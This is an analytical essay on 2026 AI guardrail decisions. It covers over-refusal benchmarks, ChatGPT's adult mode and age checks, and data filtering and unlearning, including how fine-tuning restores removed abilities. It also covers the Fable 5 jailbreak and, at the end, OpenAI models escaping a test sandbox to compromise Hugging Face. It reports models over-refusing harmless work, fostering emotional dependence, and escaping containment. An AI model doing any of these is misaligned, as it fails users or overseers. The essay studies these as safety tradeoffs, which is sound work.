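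But an average over all users can hide a much higher rate for a few of them. Most people never ask about toxins, while some biologists do every day. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein design requests, written in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target was. In one set, each request was to design a protein that binds to a given target. The first target was a human protein, the second a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. One model refused 0.1 percent of the requests and another refused 94.6 percent.

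Refusing more requests did not necessarily make a model better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues scored this ability with Youden's J, which equals 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by number of refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dangerous targets, so it presumably refused more harmless ones. These scores don't measure harm prevented. A protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote, so refusing to help design such a protein may be a mistake.

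Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, most of them small and some several years old. The two error rates had almost no correlation across the models (−0.03). The table shows results for five of the models on one set of test prompts.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer |
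|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did better on both counts, which a developer usually can't achieve just by moving a filter's cut-off. AI models did the grading, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that two graders disagreed considerably about which answers were harmful, so the right-hand column is less reliable than the left. Even so, a company that cites how often its model refuses has said very little about how often it answers harmful requests.

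### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

The calculation can be done with real numbers for OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, because reporters learned the guardrail's miss rate before the product launched. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that a "sex bot avatar" would "juice growth" and that the company had resisted the temptation, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. Two months later he announced "erotica for verified adults". He said OpenAI had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and could safely relax most restrictions, Futurism reported.

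The principle was to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would "backfire hard", because parents would not trust the age filters.

OpenAI first planned the launch for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. The guardrail was age prediction, which the company began rolling out in January. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals the software uses, such as the age of the account, the hours when the person is active, and the age they gave. When the prediction is uncertain, the software applies the under-18 restrictions. An adult restricted by mistake can have the restrictions lifted by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. The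 selfie check makes these mistakes less harmful, though no less common, so OpenAI could set a fairly strict cut-off.

The software still classed about 12 percent of minors as adults at one point, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites reporting by The Wall Street Journal. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT every week, so some 12 million of them would have had access to erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. That is true, but industry standards measure the rate of errors, and with this many young users even a 1 percent miss rate would have let in a million minors.

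The 12 million is a count of minors with access, and many would never have asked for erotica. On the other hand, those who wanted it could have borrowed an adult's account or learned what makes an account look adult, so the miss rate among them was probably higher than 12 percent. (Some later reports give an error rate of about 10 percent of users. That is a different quantity, since it may include adults whom the software took for children.)

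In January OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI about a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT, and all eight members, who are outside researchers and experts, objected. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company had already told the council that it would go ahead regardless.

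By March, OpenAI had narrowed the plan to text, with no erotic images, voice or video. That would have kept the feature from producing explicit pictures of real people, but it did less to limit what the chats could contain. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and that when engineers used data that included it, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had trouble reliably blocking scenarios involving child sexual abuse or a lack of consent.

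### What a better age check would have fixed

OpenAI could have answered the objection about minors with a better age check, by asking every user of adult mode for an identity document instead of predicting their age. Some teenagers would still have got in with a parent's help or passport, and some adults would have stayed away to protect their privacy, but the number of minors would presumably have fallen a lot.

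OpenAI's age-prediction software still seems weak. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, October 2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Over a week, testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 messages on topics like puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to its version for teenagers, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. The testers were imitating teenagers, and their accounts may have lacked other signals that the software uses, so the test doesn't yield a miss rate, but it does show that stating an age in a chat was not enough. Age limits on companion chatbots depend on similar checks.

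Even a perfect age check would not address the objection about emotional dependence, because that objection is about adults. OpenAI staff worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chats that displaced real relationships. Dropping images and voice doesn't remove this risk, since people also form attachments through text. Nolan reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025, users complained of lost friendships and romances, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the model.

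This harm is not inherent, because a perfect guardrail against dependence would still leave a product for adults who enjoy an erotic story and then close the window. But neither of OpenAI's guardrails was aimed at dependence. Attachment can grow over months of permitted messages, which neither an age check nor a filter on message content is designed to catch.

It is hard to say how much harm this would have done. The petition shows that people were attached to the model, but not that the attachment was bad for them. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, but these concerned the existing chatbot, and one of the dead was a 16-year-old boy. A serious argument on Altman's side is that the harm would fall mainly on adults who chose the product, and adults are free to do many things that are bad for them. That argument is weaker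 when nobody, including the company, can tell them how large the risk is.

OpenAI gave roughly that reason when it shelved adult mode indefinitely in late March. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) says the company cited a lack of hard data on those effects. When OpenAI delayed the launch earlier that month, it also said that other work was a higher priority for more users.

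There were commercial reasons too. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw the decision first as "a pure business decision". So the episode is poor evidence that a developer will hold back a profitable product because of residual harm. In the formula, the harm was large and uncertain, and some of OpenAI's investors thought the benefit was small, so both counted against release.

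Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has tried to limit emotional dependence directly, at least for minors. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the August 2026 version for teenagers is supposed to avoid romantic language, not encourage dependence and never imply that it has feelings. Fowler's testers found that it refused sexual roleplay, but its answers about friendship were no better than before the launch. When one tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

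## Removing a capability instead of guarding it

A developer whose guardrails let too much harm through can sometimes ship the model without the dangerous ability instead of cancelling the product. A jailbreak works on a guarded model because the model can still produce the harmful answer, and removal is meant to eliminate that ability. In 2025 Shah and colleagues called removal technically elusive. Later work suggests that one method, keeping hazardous material out of the training data, is more promising, though users can often restore the ability.

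A model can still contain knowledge that it doesn't show in its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training often adds only a "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place. Researchers therefore test a removal by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on text about the missing subject and measuring how fast the ability returns. If it returns after a few steps (small updates to the model's parameters), the model probably had it all along. The removal was real if the model has to learn the subject more or less from the beginning.

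Developers can remove a capability by changing the product's interface, the finished model or the training data. Changing the interface is easiest, and OpenAI removed voice cloning this way.

### Voice Engine

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* recounts its early history. In September 2023 the company limited its use to ChatGPT's spoken replies because of the new risks. That November it offered developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a voice actor. In March 2024 it previewed custom voices with only selected partners. It held back a broader release because of potential misuse, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI previews Voice Engine for custom synthetic voices, citing broad applications*.

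The model could always clone voices, and OpenAI used that ability to make the preset voices. If OpenAI had removed cloning from the model, it would have lost the preset voices too. Instead, it gave the public no way to supply a recording. This works well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because users can't gain the ability to upload a recording by rewording a request.

OpenAI has since brought the feature back. The Decoder reported that the company's next voice models still had only preset voices, but that it said it planned to allow custom ones. In December 2025, Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* announced broader access to custom voices. OpenAI's developer guide now describes making a voice from a short sample and a recorded statement of consent. Customers can also create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, without a recording. OpenAI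 opened this family of voice models to developers in September, in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

OpenAI replaced its removal of voice cloning with a guardrail, a consent recording. This guardrail is sensible because cloning with permission is still useful, for instance to people who are losing their speech. But a fraudster might fake the recording with another company's cloning tool, and the guardrail's miss rate would then depend partly on what competitors sell.

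The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, more than a year before OpenAI previewed its model. In early 2025, Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four, including ElevenLabs', had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. OpenAI's caution kept its model out of fraudsters' hands, but they could still use many other tools.

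### When anyone can download the model

Removing the interface works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write a new interface, and trained refusals are not much harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) noted that a few steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo refusal training, and proposed a training method meant to survive hundreds of steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reported that in later tests this method held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

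Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so its protections have to withstand attacks that people will invent later, with cheaper computing than exists today. This is a strong reason for the developer to ask, before release, whether the model needs the dangerous ability at all.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the developer prepares a collection of text for the model to forget and tries to preserve its performance on everything else. One well-known version trains the model so that its internal activity becomes random when it reads dangerous text and stays the same when it reads ordinary text. Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but it is difficult because nobody can list every form a dangerous question might take.

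Unlearning also tends not to last. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that targeted retraining can often recover the knowledge, much of which may remain in the model's weights. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles how a model processes harmful text. Its protection quickly wore off when O'Brien and colleagues trained the treated models further on WikiText, a general text collection. Companies routinely fine-tune downloaded models on their own documents, so some could remove this kind of safeguard without meaning to.

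By the reversal test, then, unlearning as it now stands is closer to a guardrail than to removal.

### Leaving the material out

Instead of guarding a capability, a developer can avoid teaching the model the subject it depends on. In data filtering, the developer finds and deletes hazardous material in the training text before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of this on language models. In it, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied the filtering.

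The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. In a looser version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

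The researchers tested what the models had failed to learn with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format, where they never saw the options side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

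The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best protections added after training could withstand.

The filtered models could still use information they had not learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models answered well, so a filtered model with a search tool could presumably look things up. The researchers point out that the user could run the same search without the model. That is a fair reply if the user only needs a fact, but less so if the user needs help understanding or applying the passage. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied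 the text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could weaken in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few fragments that a filter misses.

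Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, and fails on tendencies that need no special knowledge. If so, filtering could make a model bad at virology but would do little to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence.

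Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers already use some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues complain that the developers who mention filtering do not explain precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The most prominent filtered model in biology is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners. It learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can predict, for example, whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is likely to be harmful. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes how the team released everything, including the weights, code and training data, so that other researchers could examine and build on the model.

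Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of Evo 2's training data. As intended, Evo 2's scores had no correlation with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. They warned that further training on a specific task might get round the exclusion.

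Evo 2's developers kept phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in its training data. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that Arc researchers later trained the model further on phage data and used it to design phages that worked in the laboratory. Such phages might one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. This is a benefit of open release, but it also shows how readily users can extend such a model with their own data.

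### Whether the gap lasts

Several groups have since tried to restore what developers left out of biology models. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained Evo 2 on some species of virus and tested it on a close relative they had held back. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the relative's genome about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. More distant relatives were much harder to predict. In one virus family, 2,000 steps on the other branches did not significantly improve its predictions for the branch they had held back. They also found that Evo 2's internal activity contained some useful information about viruses even before retraining, so the filter had not removed everything.

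In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) recovered less of the capability. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people, then tested how well it predicted which mutations would help the Covid-19 virus, which was not among the 110, escape the immune system. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.59. A specialised tool scored 0.8, so a capable attacker would have had little reason to use Evo 2 for that task.

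Neither group could say how good Evo 2 would have been without the exclusion, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own protein models in pairs, one with viral proteins and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at viral proteins, by a margin that grew with model size, and about equally good at the rest. On the important task of predicting the effects of mutations, most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. The filter made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.

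They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. On the same assumptions, it cost about $15 for a model roughly a fifth of that size and about $1 for one with 150 million parameters. If the trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Although this is a long extrapolation from three model sizes, it suggests that the cost would be an obstacle for a lone hobbyist but hardly for a government.

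Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 in computing, for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting the text, and note that the harmless research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public, so filtering probably protects a language model better than a biology model.

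Skill is also a barrier, though perhaps a shrinking one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists AI help with removing safeguards as one way biosecurity risk is rising, and concludes that filtering slows or deters misusers "rather than blocking them outright". That seems right on the present evidence. Filtering may still be worth doing, since it takes few resources and developers also have to worry about people who are less skilled or less determined.

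The results also suggest that laboratories could make the gap last longer by restricting access to the most sensitive new data. Wei and colleagues found that knowledge transferred poorly between distant viruses, and Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out some viral families had little effect on the others. A model apparently needs data on the family in question, and the restriction would leave users with less of that data to add back to a model. But it would bind only people outside the organisations that hold the data, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on private or state-controlled data can do.

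### When the useful and the dangerous knowledge are the same

Developers can design a guardrail to distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist, but removing a capability denies it to both. The false-alarm rate within the removed subject is effectively 100 percent, with no threshold to adjust and no way to appeal. Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting what a model can do with viruses may slow vaccine design, which is most urgent during a pandemic.

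Removing a subject does less damage to a model's other knowledge when the subject separates cleanly from its neighbours. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, the model became slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences. Phages and human viruses are also fairly easy to separate, because biologists had already classified them. But filters sort text by topic, which only roughly predicts what a model learns to do with it, and Rathi and Radford call the method "a blunt instrument". In *Deep Ignorance*, the second reading cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged, which gives some idea of how much harmless science a simple word list removes.

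Developers could reduce the loss by making two versions, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted users. Training a separate model for each group of users would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose building both versions into one model. During training, they send text on each sensitive subject mainly to its own small module. The developer can later switch off a module, which removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

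Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module off, the model performed about as if it had never seen that material. Retraining it to regain the ability was also harder than retraining a model that had learned the material and then been trained to forget it. A single training run produced five versions of the model. The attacker in these tests was weak, with only about half a million tokens of text, and the researchers expect a stronger one to recover part of the ability.

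Filtered models can still use sensitive material supplied to them as text, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers could turn this weakness to use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model together with a database of the sensitive material, which the model can read but was never trained on. The developer would still have to vet users for access to the sensitive subject, so safety would still depend on the quality of that check. But someone who jailbreaks the public version would find much less sensitive knowledge there.

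Developers can confine a model's knowledge of virology to a module, but nobody has shown how to confine only the dangerous part. Roland and colleagues note that manufacturing vaccines and developing biological weapons require overlapping knowledge, so a vetted user who gets one kind gets much of the other. The developer can choose who has the knowledge but cannot make it safe. In software security, people find flaws in the same way whether they mean to repair or exploit them, so there may be almost no dangerous knowledge that can be separated from the useful knowledge.

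## Three 2026 decisions on models that can attack software

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with models that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic held back an entire model in April. In June it released a guarded version of a slightly stronger model to the public and limited the less guarded version to vetted users. In September OpenAI released its model widely but limited what most people could do with it.

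### Finding a flaw to fix it or to use it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner would not allow, such as reading private data. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who maintain the software don't yet know about.

To fix a security flaw, a defender reads the code, guesses where the flaw might be and runs the program to check. They often write a small exploit, called a proof of concept, to show that the flaw is real and judge how urgent it is. Then they write a patch and check that the exploit no longer works. An attacker does the same work, except for writing and testing the patch. A model that helps with the shared steps can therefore help either of them, and the request may not show which one is asking.

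*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic never explicitly trained the model to attack software. The ability came with general progress in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. A model can be better at patching than exploiting for a while, but developers can't rely on that gap. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and much of that difference disappeared with Mythos Preview.

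Some requests do reveal the user's intent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview sorts possible misuse into three categories. "Prohibited use" covers work that is hardly ever innocent, such as writing a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. "High risk dual use" includes writing exploits, and "dual use" includes looking for vulnerabilities, which legitimate users do routinely.

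A filter can block requests for worms with little harm to legitimate users. In the dual-use categories, a bank's security team and a criminal gang might type the same words, so both companies moved towards vetted access. Vetting can still fail, because an attacker may steal an approved account, and a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may never apply for one.

Fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software until something breaks, are a hopeful precedent. Researchers once worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues write that fuzzers did help attackers, but that defenders now depend on them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to favour defenders eventually too, but warn that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release the models carelessly. If they are right, that is a reason to delay a release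 while defenders catch up, but not to cancel it.

### April: Mythos Preview goes only to defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. The company had used it internally since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage Anthropic's systems.

In one test, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web page scripts into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts. They also ran their models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level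 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

The model also found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. OpenBSD is known mainly for its security. The thousand runs that turned up this flaw cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). (It would be hard to turn into a real attack, Carlini and colleagues concede.)

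Perhaps the most worrying result was that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. Writing such an exploit normally takes rare expertise, which has stopped many would-be attackers. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

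The Firefox test was limited because it left out the browser's sandbox, which contains the damage when a page takes over part of the browser. Nearly every successful run also used the same two flaws. When testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In total, it could use four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

Outside testers found that an early version of the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. They estimated that the attack would take an expert more than ten hours, and no other leading model had completed it. But the simulated network had weak security and nobody defending it. The model failed on a simulated industrial control network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended company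 networks on its own. The threat to well-defended systems was less clear, although Carlini and colleagues describe one browser attack in which the model chained four flaws and escaped two layers of sandbox.

Anthropic said it held the model back because the abilities that make it valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It added in a footnote that its own safety policy did not require this. Its formal risk assessment had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The decision was therefore a judgement by the company's managers.

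Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed by limiting the launch. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told reporters the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Anthropic chose the limited launch after a small group tried the model and gave feedback.

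Anthropic launched the model through Project Glasswing. It gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access for defensive security work, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Partners needed to do some things that a filter would normally stop, so Anthropic monitored for all three categories of misuse but blocked nothing, which left safety almost entirely dependent on who the partners were.

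Glasswing was meant to give these organisations a head start before other companies had similar models, which Graham expected in six to 18 months. But checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic had identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities by the time of the announcement, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them. People had to check each report before Anthropic sent it, so that volunteers would not be overwhelmed by false ones. Contractors who checked 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them, so checking might get faster. Someone still has to write each patch, release it and persuade users to install it.

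The period just after a patch comes out is dangerous too, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic later found that its public models could build exploits for such flaws when it turned off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview could.

### June: one model, two releases

In April, Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic said the two are the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable 5 and fewer on Mythos 5. It reported that Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview in tests of hacking skill, so the public product ran on a slightly more capable model than the one the company had withheld in April.

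Fable 5's main guardrail is a set of classifiers. When they detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the system passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Fable 5 therefore did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while users still got the stronger model for requests the classifiers didn't flag. This also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless request sets off a classifier gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

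Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block many requests it knows are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then usually reaches only harmless material, and would have to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before.

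The public release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off access for everyone.

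On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government had said it feared that hostile users would get past the guardrails, yet it let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, which had more of them. That order makes sense if officials trusted the check on users more than the filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

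By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report over 99 percent of the time. This figure is weak evidence of the guardrail's overall miss rate, because Anthropic trained the classifier against that technique and an attacker would try another. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

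According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this paraphrase is fair, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose apparent failure had led to the order.

### What the bypass amounted to

The government treated the Amazon report as evidence of a failed safeguard and a threat to national security. This was a defensible first response, because Anthropic's case for letting the public use such a model depended on the safeguards, and researchers had got round them within days. The model was so new that officials had little way of knowing what else the technique could get it to do.

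Anthropic called it a borderline case. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had reached only the safety margin, and an attacker would have gained little or nothing that other tools didn't already offer.

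Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, denied that anyone had bypassed anything. The requests worked because they were defensive, she wrote, and Anthropic could not remove the ability behind them "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". The programmer Simon Willison quoted her approvingly and, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026), complained that officials who had heard for months about models that "craft cyber attacks" now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

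Anthropic's evidence is the most useful of the three because other people can repeat the comparison with models they already have. It shows that what the Amazon researchers obtained was harmless, but it doesn't rule out that a more persistent person would have obtained something worse with the same approach. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic's fix supports Moussouris's argument. The broader filter closed the hole but raised more false alarms on debugging, the work she said would suffer. Her argument also implies a problem for public releases, though. If ordinary repair requests are enough to reveal vulnerabilities, a content filter has to interfere with repairs or let some of that ability through. This hardly matters for a model at the level of Opus 4.8, but if a model can take over fully patched programs, that is a reason to limit the strongest version to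 vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain: how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it works for.
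- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It would probably score low on ease too, since Moussouris described a manual process with several steps. Its discoverability must have risen once the dispute became news. A shared scale like this would help officials tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency, but Anthropic's outline doesn't include a score at which a developer should take a model down.

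Anthropic also started with a wide filter in biology, where it blocked almost every question at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company built something more precise. On 7 August it introduced a narrower classifier, which sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. If the new classifier still catches everything dangerous that the old one caught, at least about 85 percent of the biology requests that Fable 5 had been turning away were false alarms.

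Most of the gain went to people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for drug development. A more precise filter doesn't help where useful and dangerous research overlap. Anthropic's example is the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company has since set up a separate programme with more permissive safeguards for verified life scientists.

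### August: OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI's decision followed an accident in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that some OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Its next model, Astra, was not involved.

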